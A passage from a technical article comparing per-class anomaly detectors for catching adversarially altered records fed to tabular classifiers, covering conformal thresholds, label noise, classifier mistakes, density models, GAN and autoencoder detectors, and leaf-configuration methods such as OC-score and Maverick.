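For a method with linear running time (α = 1), the ratio is always 1, so there is no saving. Itzhakev and colleagues classify both of their detectors as linear. For the isolation forest, this slightly understates CSAD's relative training time, because each tree in the usual implementation draws at most 256 records regardless of table size. Building the trees for two classes therefore takes about twice as long as building them for one global forest, although 100 trees of 256 records take very little time to build. Prediction takes equally long in both designs, since each record passes through one detector.

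### When a class is small

The larger drawback of splitting the data is that each detector has fewer records to learn from. Only 544 of the 4,971 Twitter users are hateful, and after Itzhakev and colleagues set aside a quarter of the table for testing, about 408 remain. If the defender holds out 100 of these to set the threshold, the detector learns the hateful class from about 308 examples, each with 115 features.

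A hundred held-out records also give an imprecise threshold. p cannot be smaller than 1/101, so the detector cannot be set to a false positive rate below about 1%. For higher targets, the actual rate depends on which records were held out. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) analyses this variation. With 100 records and a target of 5%, the actual rate will lie between 2.0% and 8.9% nine times out of ten. With 10,000 records, the range is 4.6% to 5.4%.

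One remedy is to use every record for both purposes. In the cross-conformal method that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, the defender divides the class into, for example, ten parts and fits the detector ten times, each time leaving out one part and scoring it. Every record then gets a score from a detector that was not fitted on it, but the method takes more computation and gives a weaker guarantee. Another remedy is to share part of the model. The autoencoder for ships compresses all records with one shared network, then reconstructs them with a separate network for each context. A small class could benefit from what the shared network learned from a large one.

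Small classes are less of a problem for the isolation forest. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021) recommends samples of 32 to 256 records per tree. But if a class has only 308 records and each tree is trained on 256 of them, the trees all use much the same data, so a sample size closer to 32 may be better.

Duplicating records does not make a small class any larger. Itzhakev and colleagues duplicated training records of the smaller class to balance the classes for the classifier, then divided the result between the target classifier and the attacker's substitute. For the Twitter table each half has 3,320 records. That is the number one gets by copying the 408 hateful users until they equal the 3,320 others and then halving the total. Each half would contain about four copies of each hateful user. (If the division was random, the attacker's substitute also learned from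 nearly all the same hateful users as the target, which probably helps transfer attacks.)

A detector fitted to such data may mistake an odd record with four copies for a normal region, because the copies form a small cluster. Copies can also end up on both sides of the split between fitting and held-out records. This makes the held-out scores and therefore the threshold too low, so the detector flags too many new benign records. The false positive rate of 4.99% for hateful users, against 0.73% for the others, could result from this. However, the 4.99% amounts to about seven of 136 test records, and in an earlier version of the preprint the order was reversed, with 1.1% for hateful users and 2.0% for the rest. It is safer to hold out records before duplicating any and to fit the detector to unique records. Szalai and Horváth fitted their own detector to unique records when tables had thousands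 of identical rows.

### Categories and wrong labels

Itzhakev and colleagues turned categories into numbers by label encoding, which assigns 1 to the first category, 2 to the second and so on. The arbitrary order distorts the autoencoder's squared error, as it distorts L₂. In an isolation forest, one split can isolate a rare purpose at the end of the list, but a rare purpose in the middle needs two, so the one at the end looks more anomalous. The distortion matters most in the intensive-care table, where over 30% of the features are categorical. Giving each category its own yes-or-no column removes the false order but adds many columns.

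Wrong labels in the training data are more damaging, because they put records into the wrong class's detector. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) covers this situation, where the held-out data contain some misplaced outliers. Suppose a share m of the held-out "approve" records deserved rejection, and the lender sets the threshold to flag a share r of all held-out "approve" records. The detector can then flag at most r/m of the mislabelled records. An adversarial record often closely resembles the mislabelled ones, since it too is an application that deserved rejection but was marked "approve".

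In the earlier example of two bell curves four standard deviations apart, a per-class test with clean labels and a 2% false positive rate catches 95% of attacked records. If 3% of the held-out records have the wrong label, it catches 66%, and with 5% it catches 40%, which is almost exactly r/m. The false positive rate among correctly labelled records also drops to nearly zero. The lender would therefore see few false alarms and might think the detector was working well.

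Small classes are especially vulnerable to labelling errors. People labelled the Twitter users by hand, and whether someone is hateful is partly a matter of opinion. If the annotators wrongly marked 1% of the non-hateful users as hateful, about 44 of the 544 records in the hateful class, or 8%, would be wrong.

### When the classifier makes an honest mistake

Even with perfect labels, CSAD has the structural problem that appeared in the bell-curve example: a benign record that the classifier gets wrong goes to the wrong class's detector, just as an adversarial record does. The overall false positive rate is

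accuracy × a + (1 − accuracy) × b

where a is the share of correctly classified benign records that the detector flags, and b is the share of misclassified ones. The classifiers that Itzhakev and colleagues trained on intensive-care records had accuracies of 77% to 80%. With 80% accuracy and a = 3%, close to the rates they report for that table, the result depends heavily on b.

| Misclassified benign records flagged (b) | Overall false positive rate |
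|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 12.4% |
| 90% | 20.4% |

How large b is depends on why the classifier errs. If the two classes are bell curves 1.68 standard deviations apart, the best possible classifier is right 80% of the time. Its mistakes are records from one class that lie well inside the other, so the other class's detector rarely flags them and b is close to zero. A per-class test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% then has an overall rate of only 2.5%, because the classifier sends the records in one tail of each class to the other detector, which does not flag them. If the curves are instead four standard deviations apart and a poor classifier gets a random fifth of the records wrong, accuracy is still 80%, but the same test flags 98% of the mistakes and the overall false positive rate is 24%. Real classifiers make both kinds of mistake, and a defender cannot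 work out the proportion from accuracy alone.

The problem is worse for rare classes. The gradient-boosting classifier for the intensive-care table had an accuracy of 80%, recognised 77% of deaths and was right in 82% of its predictions of death. These figures are consistent only if about half of the test records were deaths, whereas 9.4% of patients in the full table died. They also imply that the classifier wrongly predicted death for about 17% of survivors. Among 1,000 patients with the full table's death rate, it would predict death correctly for about 72 and wrongly for about 153. Survivors would then make up two thirds of the benign records that reach the detector for deaths. If the detector flagged half of these survivors' records, its false positive rate would be about 35%.

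The published false positive rates probably leave this effect out. Itzhakev and colleagues report one rate for each class of each table, although they tested four classifiers that make different mistakes. This suggests they grouped benign records by true class. They also made their adversarial records only from records the classifier had classified correctly. That is sensible for measuring attacks, but it excludes the classifier's ordinary mistakes from the adversarial records too.

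A defender can restore the intended rate by setting each threshold on held-out records grouped by predicted class, including misclassified ones. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates by predicted class in a system that classifies exploding stars and similar events from their light. This method has the same drawback as wrong labels. If survivors make up 68% of the records in the "death" group and the intended rate is 3%, the detector can flag at most 3/68, or 4.4%, of those survivors. It would miss nearly all adversarial records that resemble them, though it could still catch ones that look even less like the records of patients who died.

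A lender that treats a flag as evidence of fraud penalizes honest applicants for the classifier's errors. Using flags only to send files to a loan officer can substantially improve the classifier's accuracy on the rest. For example, if the classifier is 80% accurate on benign records, and the detector flags 3% of those classified correctly (a) and 50% of those misclassified (b), it flags 124 of 1,000 benign records, including 100 that were misclassified. The classifier is then 89% accurate on the remaining 876, compared with 80% on all 1,000.

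As in the two-ring example, the lender still needs a separate rule that rejects uncertain predictions. Sasli and colleagues found that anomaly scores and the classifier's uncertainty flagged largely different errors. Uncertainty was better at finding errors near the boundary between known classes, while anomaly scores were better at finding unfamiliar objects that the classifier had confidently mislabelled.

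## Which other models can describe the records of one class?

The five steps of CSAD work with any model that gives higher scores to records less typical of a class, such as an isolation forest or an autoencoder. Researchers have proposed many others, mostly for image classifiers. They differ in their assumptions about the shape of a class, how many records they need and how they handle categorical features.

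### One centre per class

The simplest option describes a class by its average record and by how the features vary around it. Let μ_c be the mean of class c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a record from the class is

d²(x, c) = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Mahalanobis distance (d) resembles L₂ distance, but it measures each difference against the usual variation in that direction. Suppose that among approved applicants, monthly debt payments and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is one standard deviation above the mean on both has a d² of 1.1. If the payments are one standard deviation above the mean and the ratio is one below, d² is 10, although the straight-line distance is the same. The measure can therefore detect contradictory pairs of values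 that are hard to isolate with an isolation forest.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied this distance to the values in the hidden layers of image classifiers. They gave each class its own mean but used one Σ for all classes. With 115 features, as in the Twitter table, Σ has 6,670 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from about 308 hateful users. If the classes share Σ, most of the data for estimating it comes from the larger class, and the smaller class only has to provide estimates of its own 115 means. Sharing Σ assumes that the features vary in the same way in both classes.

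Their score measures the distance to the closest class centre, whatever class the classifier predicted. On the raw features of a table, this would lose the advantage of a per-class detector. In the example with two bell curves four standard deviations apart, the attacked record at 0.5 is only half a standard deviation from the centre of class 0, so it would pass. The distance to the closest class can still be informative in hidden layers, where an attacked image may be far from every class, but a lender should measure the distance to the predicted class.

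Lee and colleagues also combined the scores of several layers, with weights learned from attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the combined score for one of their networks reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.958 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that fools the classifier. When they learned the weights from a simpler attack instead, the area fell slightly to 0.939 against Carlini–Wagner, but from 0.916 to 0.781 against another attack, DeepFool. A detector tuned on known attacks may therefore do much worse on others.

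If one feature is an exact sum of others, Σ has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the matrix often has no inverse in hidden layers, and that a pseudo-inverse takes its place. A pseudo-inverse ignores any direction in which the data never vary, and those directions matter a great deal in a table. For example, if total debt always equals card debt plus other debt in benign records, a record whose figures don't add up departs from the class in such a direction, and the pseudo-inverse gives that part of the departure no weight. Adding a small constant to every variance in Σ gives that part a very large weight instead.

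*CADE* (2021), a system for malware and network traffic, also measures distances to class centres. It trains an autoencoder whose compressed layer brings records of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It then compares a record's distance from each centre with the distances usual for that class. Its purpose is to find malware unlike anything in the training data, so it flags only records that are far from every class. An adversarial record that still resembles its original class would probably go undetected unless the defender restricted the comparison to the predicted class.

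### Classes with more than one cluster

A single centre describes some classes badly. Approved applicants may include young renters with no debts and homeowners with large mortgages, and their average is an applicant who hardly exists. A kernel density estimate avoids the problem by placing a small bump on every training record of the class and adding up the bumps:

f(x|c) ∝ (1/n_c) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / σ²)

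The sum runs over the n_c training records of class c. The bandwidth σ sets the width of the bumps. If σ is too small, the estimate has a spike at each training record and is close to zero between records. If σ is too large, the estimate blurs the class into one lump. More records allow a smaller bandwidth.

A kernel density needs only a distance between records, so it can handle categories if the distance does, for example by counting mismatches. As with other densities, a change in one feature is diluted when there are many. For a class with two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared distance from a benign record to the rest is about 4, give or take 2. With 115 such features, it is about 230, give or take 15. Moving one feature from its mean to three standard deviations away adds 9, which is large compared with 2 but not with 15. Real features are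 correlated, so the problem is milder in practice.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, computed this density for the predicted class in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. A later test found that their detector gave attacked CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than the originals in 80% of cases. In their own test with the Carlini–Wagner attack, the density fell in 92% of cases. They used a version of the attack that concentrates its changes in a few pixels, which may explain part of the difference.

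They expected the density to miss images that land close to the wrong class, so they added a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times, each time with a random set of units switched off, and measured how much the answers varied. A small model trained on attacked images then combined the two measures. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.926 on handwritten digits and 0.855 on CIFAR-10, tested against the same four kinds of attack used to train it.

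A Gaussian mixture is a compromise between one cloud and a bump on every record. It describes a class as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clouds:

p(x|c) = Σ_k w_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

Miller and colleagues used such mixtures for the densities in their divergence test, and chose K with a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. For hidden layers whose values cannot be negative, they took logarithms first. The same step would suit incomes and debts, which have long right tails.

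Each cloud has its own covariance matrix, so 115 features require 6,785 numbers per cloud. Keeping only the variances reduces this to 230, but each cloud then treats its features as unrelated, and the model becomes much worse at detecting contradictions between them. When Wang and colleagues reimplemented the method, they also found that the criterion can lead to far too few clouds when there are many features. They used an autoencoder to compress the data before fitting the mixtures.

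One version of Miller and colleagues' method models every pair of features separately. They reasoned that a few strange values barely affect the joint density of hundreds of features but stand out in the pairs that contain them. This addresses the dilution problem, and 300 records are enough to estimate the density of two features reasonably well. However, pairs cannot reveal every contradiction. In the altered loan application, for instance, the contradiction may appear only when debt payments, income and ratio are considered together.

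### A generator for each class

A generative adversarial network (GAN) does not require the defender to choose a shape for the density. It consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional version, in which the generator also receives a class c and produces G(z|c), and the discriminator also estimates the probability of each class. After training on benign images, the GAN provides three statistics for an image x with predicted class ŷ:

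- D(x), the probability that x is real;
- p(ŷ|x), the discriminator's own probability for the predicted class;
- min_z ‖x − G(z|ŷ)‖², the smallest reconstruction error that the generator can achieve when told to produce the predicted class.

If an attack makes a classifier read a 6 as a 7, for example, the generator has to imitate the altered 6 by producing a 7. The reconstruction error should then be large and both probabilities low. One detector adds the logarithms of the two probabilities, another uses only the reconstruction error, and a third fits a multivariate normal distribution to all three statistics on benign images and flags images far outside it.

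They compared these detectors with earlier ones on three image collections. For each detector, they computed the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates below 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over this range, which would be 10% for a detector that flags images at random. These are the results for Carlini–Wagner attacks that made the classifier more than 90% confident in the wrong class.

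| Detector | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN without classes (f-AnoGAN) | 49% | 29% | 29% |
| Kernel density | 95% | 27% | 27% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93% | 52% | 46% |
| Mixtures with divergence test | 86% | 80% | 66% |
| Class-conditional GAN, two probabilities | 96% | 94% | 77% |
| Class-conditional GAN, reconstruction error | 76% | 9% | not reported |
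| Class-conditional GAN, all three | 96% | 90% | not reported |

The two probabilities did best on both collections of photographs and beat f-AnoGAN, the GAN without classes, by a wide margin. The predicted class may not explain the whole margin, because f-AnoGAN is also a different network with different statistics. A cleaner test would compare log D(x) alone with log D(x) + log p(ŷ|x) from the same discriminator, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

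The reconstruction error was no better than chance on CIFAR-10, even though it used the predicted class. The generator could not reproduce varied photographs, so the error was high for benign images too. CSAD's class autoencoders could have the same problem. Before relying on one, a defender should check that it reproduces held-out benign records of its class much better than benign records of other classes.

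When Wang and colleagues trained the GAN on the output of the classifier's first layer instead of the image itself, the CIFAR-10 detection rate for the two probabilities fell from 94% to 90%. For deeper layers, they plot the attacked cats and real dogs but give no detection rates. The finding that detection worsens in layers nearer the output therefore rests on one measured layer and some plots, though the trend is plausible. Tree ensembles have no hidden layers, so the choice of layer does not arise for them.

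The discriminator can also suggest a correction. For 83% to 84% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that the two-probability detector caught, the class that the discriminator ranked highest, excluding ŷ, was the right one. With only two classes, a correct flag would mean that the other class is the right one.

Adapting the method to tables would take some work, because a generator produces continuous numbers and categories need special treatment. The image collections had between 500 and 6,000 training images per class. Training took from under five minutes for the digits to 15 hours for Tiny-ImageNet. The trained discriminator took 0.002 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, while the search for the best z took 12.9 seconds.

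### One model shared by all classes

King and colleagues designed their conditional autoencoder for tables. It is a single network that receives the context as an extra input. For a per-class detector, the context would be the true class in training and the predicted class for new records.

The network first replaces every value of every feature with a learned list of numbers. An encoder compresses these lists together with the context, and a decoder uses the result and the context to assign a probability to each possible value of each remaining feature. The anomaly score is

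s(x, c) = −Σᵢ log q(xᵢ)

where q(xᵢ) is the probability that the decoder gave to the actual value of feature i. A loan purpose with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the score, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. (In training, a further term keeps the compressed records close to a chosen distribution.)

Treating each value as a separate symbol suits categories well, because it imposes no order on them. It suits numbers less well, since incomes of $60,000 and $60,001 become unrelated symbols, and any value absent from training gets the symbol for unknown values. A lender would do better to group incomes into bands first.

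With context, the network's average area under the ROC curve across eight tables was 0.797, compared with 0.760 without it. The gain was less consistent than King and colleagues suggest. The score rose on four tables, stayed the same on two and fell on two, though they elsewhere report no change for one of the tables where it fell. When they picked the best context for each table after seeing the results, the average was 0.839, an upper limit that a defender could not count on reaching. The anomalies were ordinary ones, such as malicious logins, not records altered to fool a classifier.

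Sharing one network may also make attacks harder to detect. Unlike an autoencoder fitted to one class, a shared network has learned to reproduce both approved and rejected applications, and its encoder receives the whole record. It may therefore reproduce an application that deserved rejection quite well even when the context is set to "approve", since training does not penalise this. A defender can check by relabelling some benign rejected applications as "approve" and seeing whether their scores rise.

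Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, go further and use one model for all tables. Their network, ICED, reads a set of records D as context and scores a new record q in a single pass, without any fitting:

f(q|D) ≈ log p(q) + constant

The model was trained once, on artificial tables whose true densities were known. A lender could supply a sample of approved applications as D and submit each newly approved application as q. To get a detector for another class, the lender would only have to replace D with a sample from that class.

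Each artificial table had 2 to 50 features and supplied 200 to 2,000 context records. The roughly 308 hateful users would be enough records, but their 115 features are well above the maximum of 50, as are the 74 in the intensive-care table. The artificial tables also had at most five categorical features, all independent of the other features, so the training included no examples of a category that depends on a number, as the purpose of a loan may depend on its size.

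Scores from different contexts are also on different scales, because Marszałek and colleagues shifted and stretched the log densities of every table to a common range in training. This does not matter if the defender only compares a record's score with a threshold for the same class, but it would distort a comparison between a record's scores under two classes.

On a collection of benchmark tables, ICED ranked third of 26 methods at finding outliers, both when the context was clean (average area under the ROC curve of 0.883) and when it contained unlabelled anomalies (0.767). Gaussian mixtures did almost as well with a clean context (0.879) but fell to 0.659 with a contaminated one. A lender who suspects that some "approve" labels are wrong therefore has a reason to avoid Gaussian mixtures. Marszałek and colleagues used single-class contexts only to generate extra training data, and did not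 test ICED on adversarial records.

### Comparing the predicted class with another

All the scores so far can be high simply because a record is unusual. For example, an honest applicant with an unusual career may fit neither the approved nor the rejected applications. Comparing how well a record fits two classes removes much of this effect, because whatever makes the record unusual lowers its fit to both.

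Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, make this comparison with two autoencoders. They study explanations of the form "the bank would have approved the loan if these values had been different". They want the changed record to be typical of the new class, and their example resembles the argument for per-class detection. A model values a house below £500,000, and increasing the number of bedrooms in its record raises the valuation above that. The changed record is still similar to those of houses in general, but not to those of houses worth more than £500,000, because its floor area is typical of a cheaper house.

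Their score, IM1, divides the reconstruction error under the new class's autoencoder by the error under the original class's autoencoder:

IM1(x) = ‖x − AE_new(x)‖² / (‖x − AE_orig(x)‖² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A defender would put the predicted class in the numerator. The defender does not know the original class, but with two classes it must be the other one. With more than two classes, the defender could use whichever other class reproduces the record best.

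Suppose the altered loan application has an error of 0.9 under the "approve" autoencoder and 0.3 under the "reject" one, while the applicant with the unusual career has errors of 0.9 and 1.1. A threshold of 0.6 on the first error flags both applicants. The ratios of the first error to the second are 3.0 and 0.8, so a threshold of 1.5 on the ratio flags only the altered application. However, a record that fits both classes equally badly would have a ratio near 1 and pass, so it makes sense to keep a global detector as well.

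Van Looveren and Klaise tested IM1 on a table of breast tumours with 30 features. They changed 19 records, five times each, until a neural network gave them the other class. The average IM1 was 2.07 when the search only kept the changes small and few, and 0.94 or lower when it also pulled the record towards real examples of the new class. An IM1 threshold would therefore tend to catch the first kind of change and miss the second, so attackers who imitate the target class could evade it. They report no scores for unaltered records, so the experiment gives no detection or false positive rates.

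Experiments on images give better evidence that a second class helps. Miller and colleagues trained their densities on clean digits and then added random noise to the benign test images. The kernel density of the predicted class alone separated attacked images from benign ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78. The divergence test, which also uses the most likely other class, reached 0.92. Presumably the noise made benign images less likely under every class, and comparing two classes cancelled part of that effect. The comparison might also help a lender whose applicants change during a recession.

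Comparing classes does not separate adversarial samples from the classifier's mistakes on benign records, which also fit another class better than the predicted one. Miller and colleagues give these mistakes less weight by dividing the divergence by the rate at which the classifier confuses the two classes on benign data. A cat labelled "dog" then counts for less than a cat labelled "truck". With only two classes, each predicted class has one alternative, so a separate threshold for each predicted class achieves the same effect.

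*MANDA* (2021), a detector for network intrusion systems, finds which class's records surround the new record and flags the record if that class differs from the classifier's label. This is close to testing only the agreement term in the earlier formula. MANDA also adds slight random noise to the record and checks whether the classifier's label changes, because many attacks move a record only just past the boundary between classes. Unlike the other models in this section, it has been tested on the kind of data that CSAD is meant for, in this case adversarial versions of network connection records.

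| Model | Main assumption about a class | Data needed | Categories | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | One cloud, with the same spread in every class | Modest if classes share Σ | Poor fit | Attacked images |
| Kernel density | Typical records have close neighbours | Grows quickly with the number of features | Possible with a suitable distance | Attacked images |
| Gaussian mixture | A few clouds | Large unless clouds keep only variances | Poor fit | Attacked images |
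| Class-conditional GAN | No fixed shape | 500 to 6,000 images per class in tests | Need special treatment | Attacked images |
| Conditional autoencoder | Features are predictable given the class | Shared between classes | Good fit | Ordinary anomalies in tables |
| ICED | Resembles the artificial training tables | 200 to 2,000 records in training | At most five in training | Ordinary anomalies in tables |
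| CADE | A compact cluster after compression | Labelled records of every class | Depend on the encoding | Unfamiliar malware and network attacks |
| IM1 | Each class needs its own reconstruction | Enough for two autoencoders | Depend on the encoding | Explanations for images and a table |
| MANDA | Neighbouring records share a class | Labelled records of every class | Depend on the encoding | Adversarial network records |

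## Can a detector watch how the classifier reaches its answer?

All the models so far compare a record's features with those of its predicted class. A detector can instead check whether the classifier reached its answer in the usual way for that class. In a tree ensemble, approved applicants normally gain points from several groups of trees, such as those that test income, debts and past bankruptcies. The applicant who overstated their income gains nearly all their points from the income trees.

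An image classifier's internal layers can mislead a detector, because the layers nearest the output carry the classifier's error. A tree ensemble is less exposed to this problem. An attack has to change the trees' combined output, but any tree that tests only unedited features still sends the altered record to the same leaf as before. However, the defender needs access to the trees, which a lender that rents its scoring model may not have.

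### The leaves a record reaches

A record's output configuration is the ordered list of leaves it reaches, one in each of the ensemble's M trees:

OC(x) = (l₁, l₂, …, l_M)

The configuration of leaves that a record reaches determines the ensemble's total and therefore its prediction. Even small ensembles have far more possible configurations than a table has records. Devos and colleagues trained eight trees on 20,600 California housing records with eight features and counted 385,214 possible configurations, so most never occur in the training data. They suspected that adversarial records exploit this, with small changes that produce configurations unlike any in the training data.

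Their detector, OC-score, starts from the training records that the ensemble classifies correctly. It stores their configurations in a separate reference set R_c for each class c. To compare two configurations, it uses the Hamming distance h, which is the number of trees in which the two records reach different leaves. (Users of random forests have long measured the similarity of records in an equivalent way, by counting the trees in which they share a leaf.) A new record's score is its distance to the nearest configuration in the reference set of its predicted class:

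OC-score(x) = min h(OC(x), o′), over all o′ in R_ŷ

The score is a whole number between 0 and M, and the defender flags records whose score exceeds a threshold. The defender does not need to train an extra model.

### An example with five trees

Suppose the lender's ensemble has five trees with one test each, and approves an application if the total is above zero.

| Tree | Test | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
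| 1 | Income below $55,000? | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 2 | Income below $58,000? | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Any past bankruptcy? | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 4 | Debt-to-income ratio above 28%? | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 5 | Income below $50,000? | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Only 16 of the 32 combinations of leaves are possible because, for example, an income below $50,000 is also below $55,000. The next table shows four reference applications and two new ones. A plus or minus sign marks the leaf each application reaches in trees 1 to 5.

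| Application | Income | Bankruptcy | Ratio | Leaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, approved | $75,000 | no | 20% | + + + + + | +2.1 |
| Reference, approved | $56,000 | no | 24% | + − + + + | +1.1 |
| Reference, rejected | $57,000 | yes | 33% | + − − − + | −0.3 |
| Reference, rejected | $45,000 | yes | 35% | − − − − − | −2.1 |
| New, altered | $60,000 | yes | 30% | + + − − + | +0.7 |
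| New, honest | $62,000 | no | 30% | + + + − + | +1.5 |

The ensemble approves both new applications. The altered one differs from the nearest approved reference in trees 3 and 4, so its OC-score is 2. The honest one differs only in tree 4 and scores 1. A lender that flags scores above 1 catches the altered application and passes the honest one.

If the lender merged the two reference sets, the altered application would score only 1, because it differs from the first rejected reference in tree 2 alone. Both new applications would then have the same score, so in this example the scores differ only because each application is compared with the references for its predicted class.

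The applicant can also lower the score by making the ratio match the stated income. For an income of $60,000, the correct ratio is 26%. Entering it changes the leaf in tree 4, so the score falls to 1 and the altered application passes.

### How well OC-score detects attacks

In their 2022 preprint, Devos and colleagues tested OC-score on eight datasets with three kinds of tree ensemble. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A random forest combines trees built independently. GROOT is a random forest with tests chosen to resist small changes to a record. The researchers made three sets of adversarial records. One set used the smallest changes that altered the prediction, and the other two allowed changes of up to two and five times the median of those smallest changes.

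The preprint gives its detection results only as plots. The published version, *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023), gives exact figures but has a different design. It replaces two of the datasets and uses four attack methods instead of three sizes. Two of the attacks look for the smallest successful change, which usually produces a wrong answer with low confidence, while the other two tend to produce high-confidence errors. Each test set contains 500 adversarial records from each attack and 2,000 unaltered ones.

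They compared OC-score with four other detectors. Two were global anomaly detectors on the raw features: an isolation forest and the local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the data are around a record with how densely packed they are around its neighbours. The third, called ambiguity, measures how close the classifier's probability is to 50%. The fourth, ML-LOO, sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how much the resulting change in probability varies between features. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the eight datasets.

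| Detector | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Isolation forest | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ML-LOO | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

OC-score has a clear lead, but a detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 can still miss many adversarial records at a strict threshold. If the scores of clean and adversarial records followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about two thirds of the adversarial records at a 2% false positive rate.

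The global detectors did best on GROOT, where attacks need larger changes. In the preprint, the smallest change an attack needed on a table of forest cover types had a median of 1.4% of a feature's range for XGBoost, 8% for random forests and 50% for GROOT. A change of half the range can make a record an outlier among all benign records. On confident attacks against GROOT, the local outlier factor reached 0.90, close to OC-score's 0.93.

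Ambiguity did slightly better than OC-score on the attacks that leave the classifier unsure, with 0.98 against 0.94 for XGBoost. On confident attacks it fell to 0.63, while OC-score reached 0.97. In one case in the preprint, the classifier was more confident about the records with the largest adversarial changes than about ordinary records, so ambiguity ranked the two groups in the wrong order. A defender could reasonably use both detectors, since ambiguity takes almost no computation.

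These results support OC-score as a detector, but they provide little evidence of how much the predicted class contributes. OC-score differs from the isolation forest in at least two ways, because it uses leaves instead of raw features and compares a record only with its predicted class. Testing an isolation forest for each class and an OC-score with merged reference sets would separate these effects, but Devos and colleagues tested neither. The five-tree example shows that merging the sets can hurt detection, but we don't know how often it would in ensembles of 50 to 100 trees.

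The theorem in the published version does not settle this either. It states that records with rare configurations have higher expected scores than records with common ones, provided that rare configurations also have few reference records near them. This conclusion is plausible but close to the theorem's own assumption. The theorem applies to attacks only if they produce rare configurations, which is the hypothesis being tested. It also defines "rare" relative to benign records of all classes together.

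An experiment in the preprint's appendix gives better support. Devos and colleagues altered records once adversarially and once at random, with the same number of changed features and the same largest change. The adversarial changes moved the records to different leaves in many more trees. The gap was smaller on tables with few features, where a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use. But the experiment measures distance from the original record, and an altered record can move far from its original and still land close to a genuine record of the predicted class.

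### Honest mistakes and missing constraints

A per-class detector can mistake the classifier's ordinary errors for attacks, and the published results contain some good news about this. The 2,000 unaltered records in each test set were a random selection, so they should include ordinary errors. On the forest cover table, XGBoost was right 89% of the time in the preprint, and the published version used the same settings. OC-score's area there was 1.0 after rounding, so at least 0.995. This is possible only if a random adversarial record outscored a random misclassified benign one at least 95% of the time:

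(0.995 − 0.89) / 0.11 ≈ 0.95

On that table, ordinary errors mostly reached familiar combinations of leaves. The table has 581,000 records, so the reference sets cover even unusual cases well, and the result may not carry over to smaller tables. On higgs, a physics table where XGBoost was right 85% of the time, OC-score's area was 0.90. That would be consistent with ordinary errors looking much like attacks.

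The attacks were also less restricted than a loan applicant would be. They limited the largest change to any one feature, but they were not described as holding immutable features fixed or keeping dependent features consistent. Two of the eight datasets were images. The experiment therefore shows that OC-score detects attacks that optimise against trees, but not how well it detects attacks that keep the features consistent.

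### A test by another laboratory

Researchers at another university got mixed results with OC-score. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024) compared it with their own detector on four tables of network and vehicle traffic. Half the test records were adversarial, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. OC-score reached 97% and 98% on two tables but only 50% and 56% on the others, even though they tuned its threshold for the best result. They were promoting their own detector, which reached at least 98% on all four tables, but that gave them no obvious reason to report such uneven results for OC-score.

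The researchers do not explain the failures. The 56% came from a random forest with 25 trees on messages from a 2019 Ford. In a later paper, the same researchers report 100% accuracy for OC-score on the same dataset with 254 trees. More trees allow finer distinctions, since 25 trees permit only 26 different scores. But an XGBoost model with 25 trees gave 97% on another dataset, and the attacks and data preparation also changed between the two papers. Defenders should test OC-score on their own ensemble before relying on it.

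### An autoencoder for output configurations

In the later paper, *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) tried to make the method faster. The parts of a car exchange messages over a shared network, and an intrusion detection system has to judge each message before the next arrives. On the faster networks they considered, it has 112 microseconds to do this. OC-score compares every message with a whole reference set, which takes too long. When they replaced this exact search with standard approximate searches, the false positive rate became unacceptable.

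The Maverick system trains an autoencoder to reproduce the configurations of correctly classified training records. It flags a message if the autoencoder reproduces its configuration badly. The tests used messages from two cars, with 254 trees in each case and attacks crafted on a substitute model.

| | 2019 Ford | 2021 Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of OC-score | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy of Maverick | 1.000 | 0.999 |
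| Time per message, OC-score | 6,299 µs | 31,539 µs |
| Time per message, Maverick | 74 µs | 56 µs |
| Reported speed-up | 85 times | 563 times |

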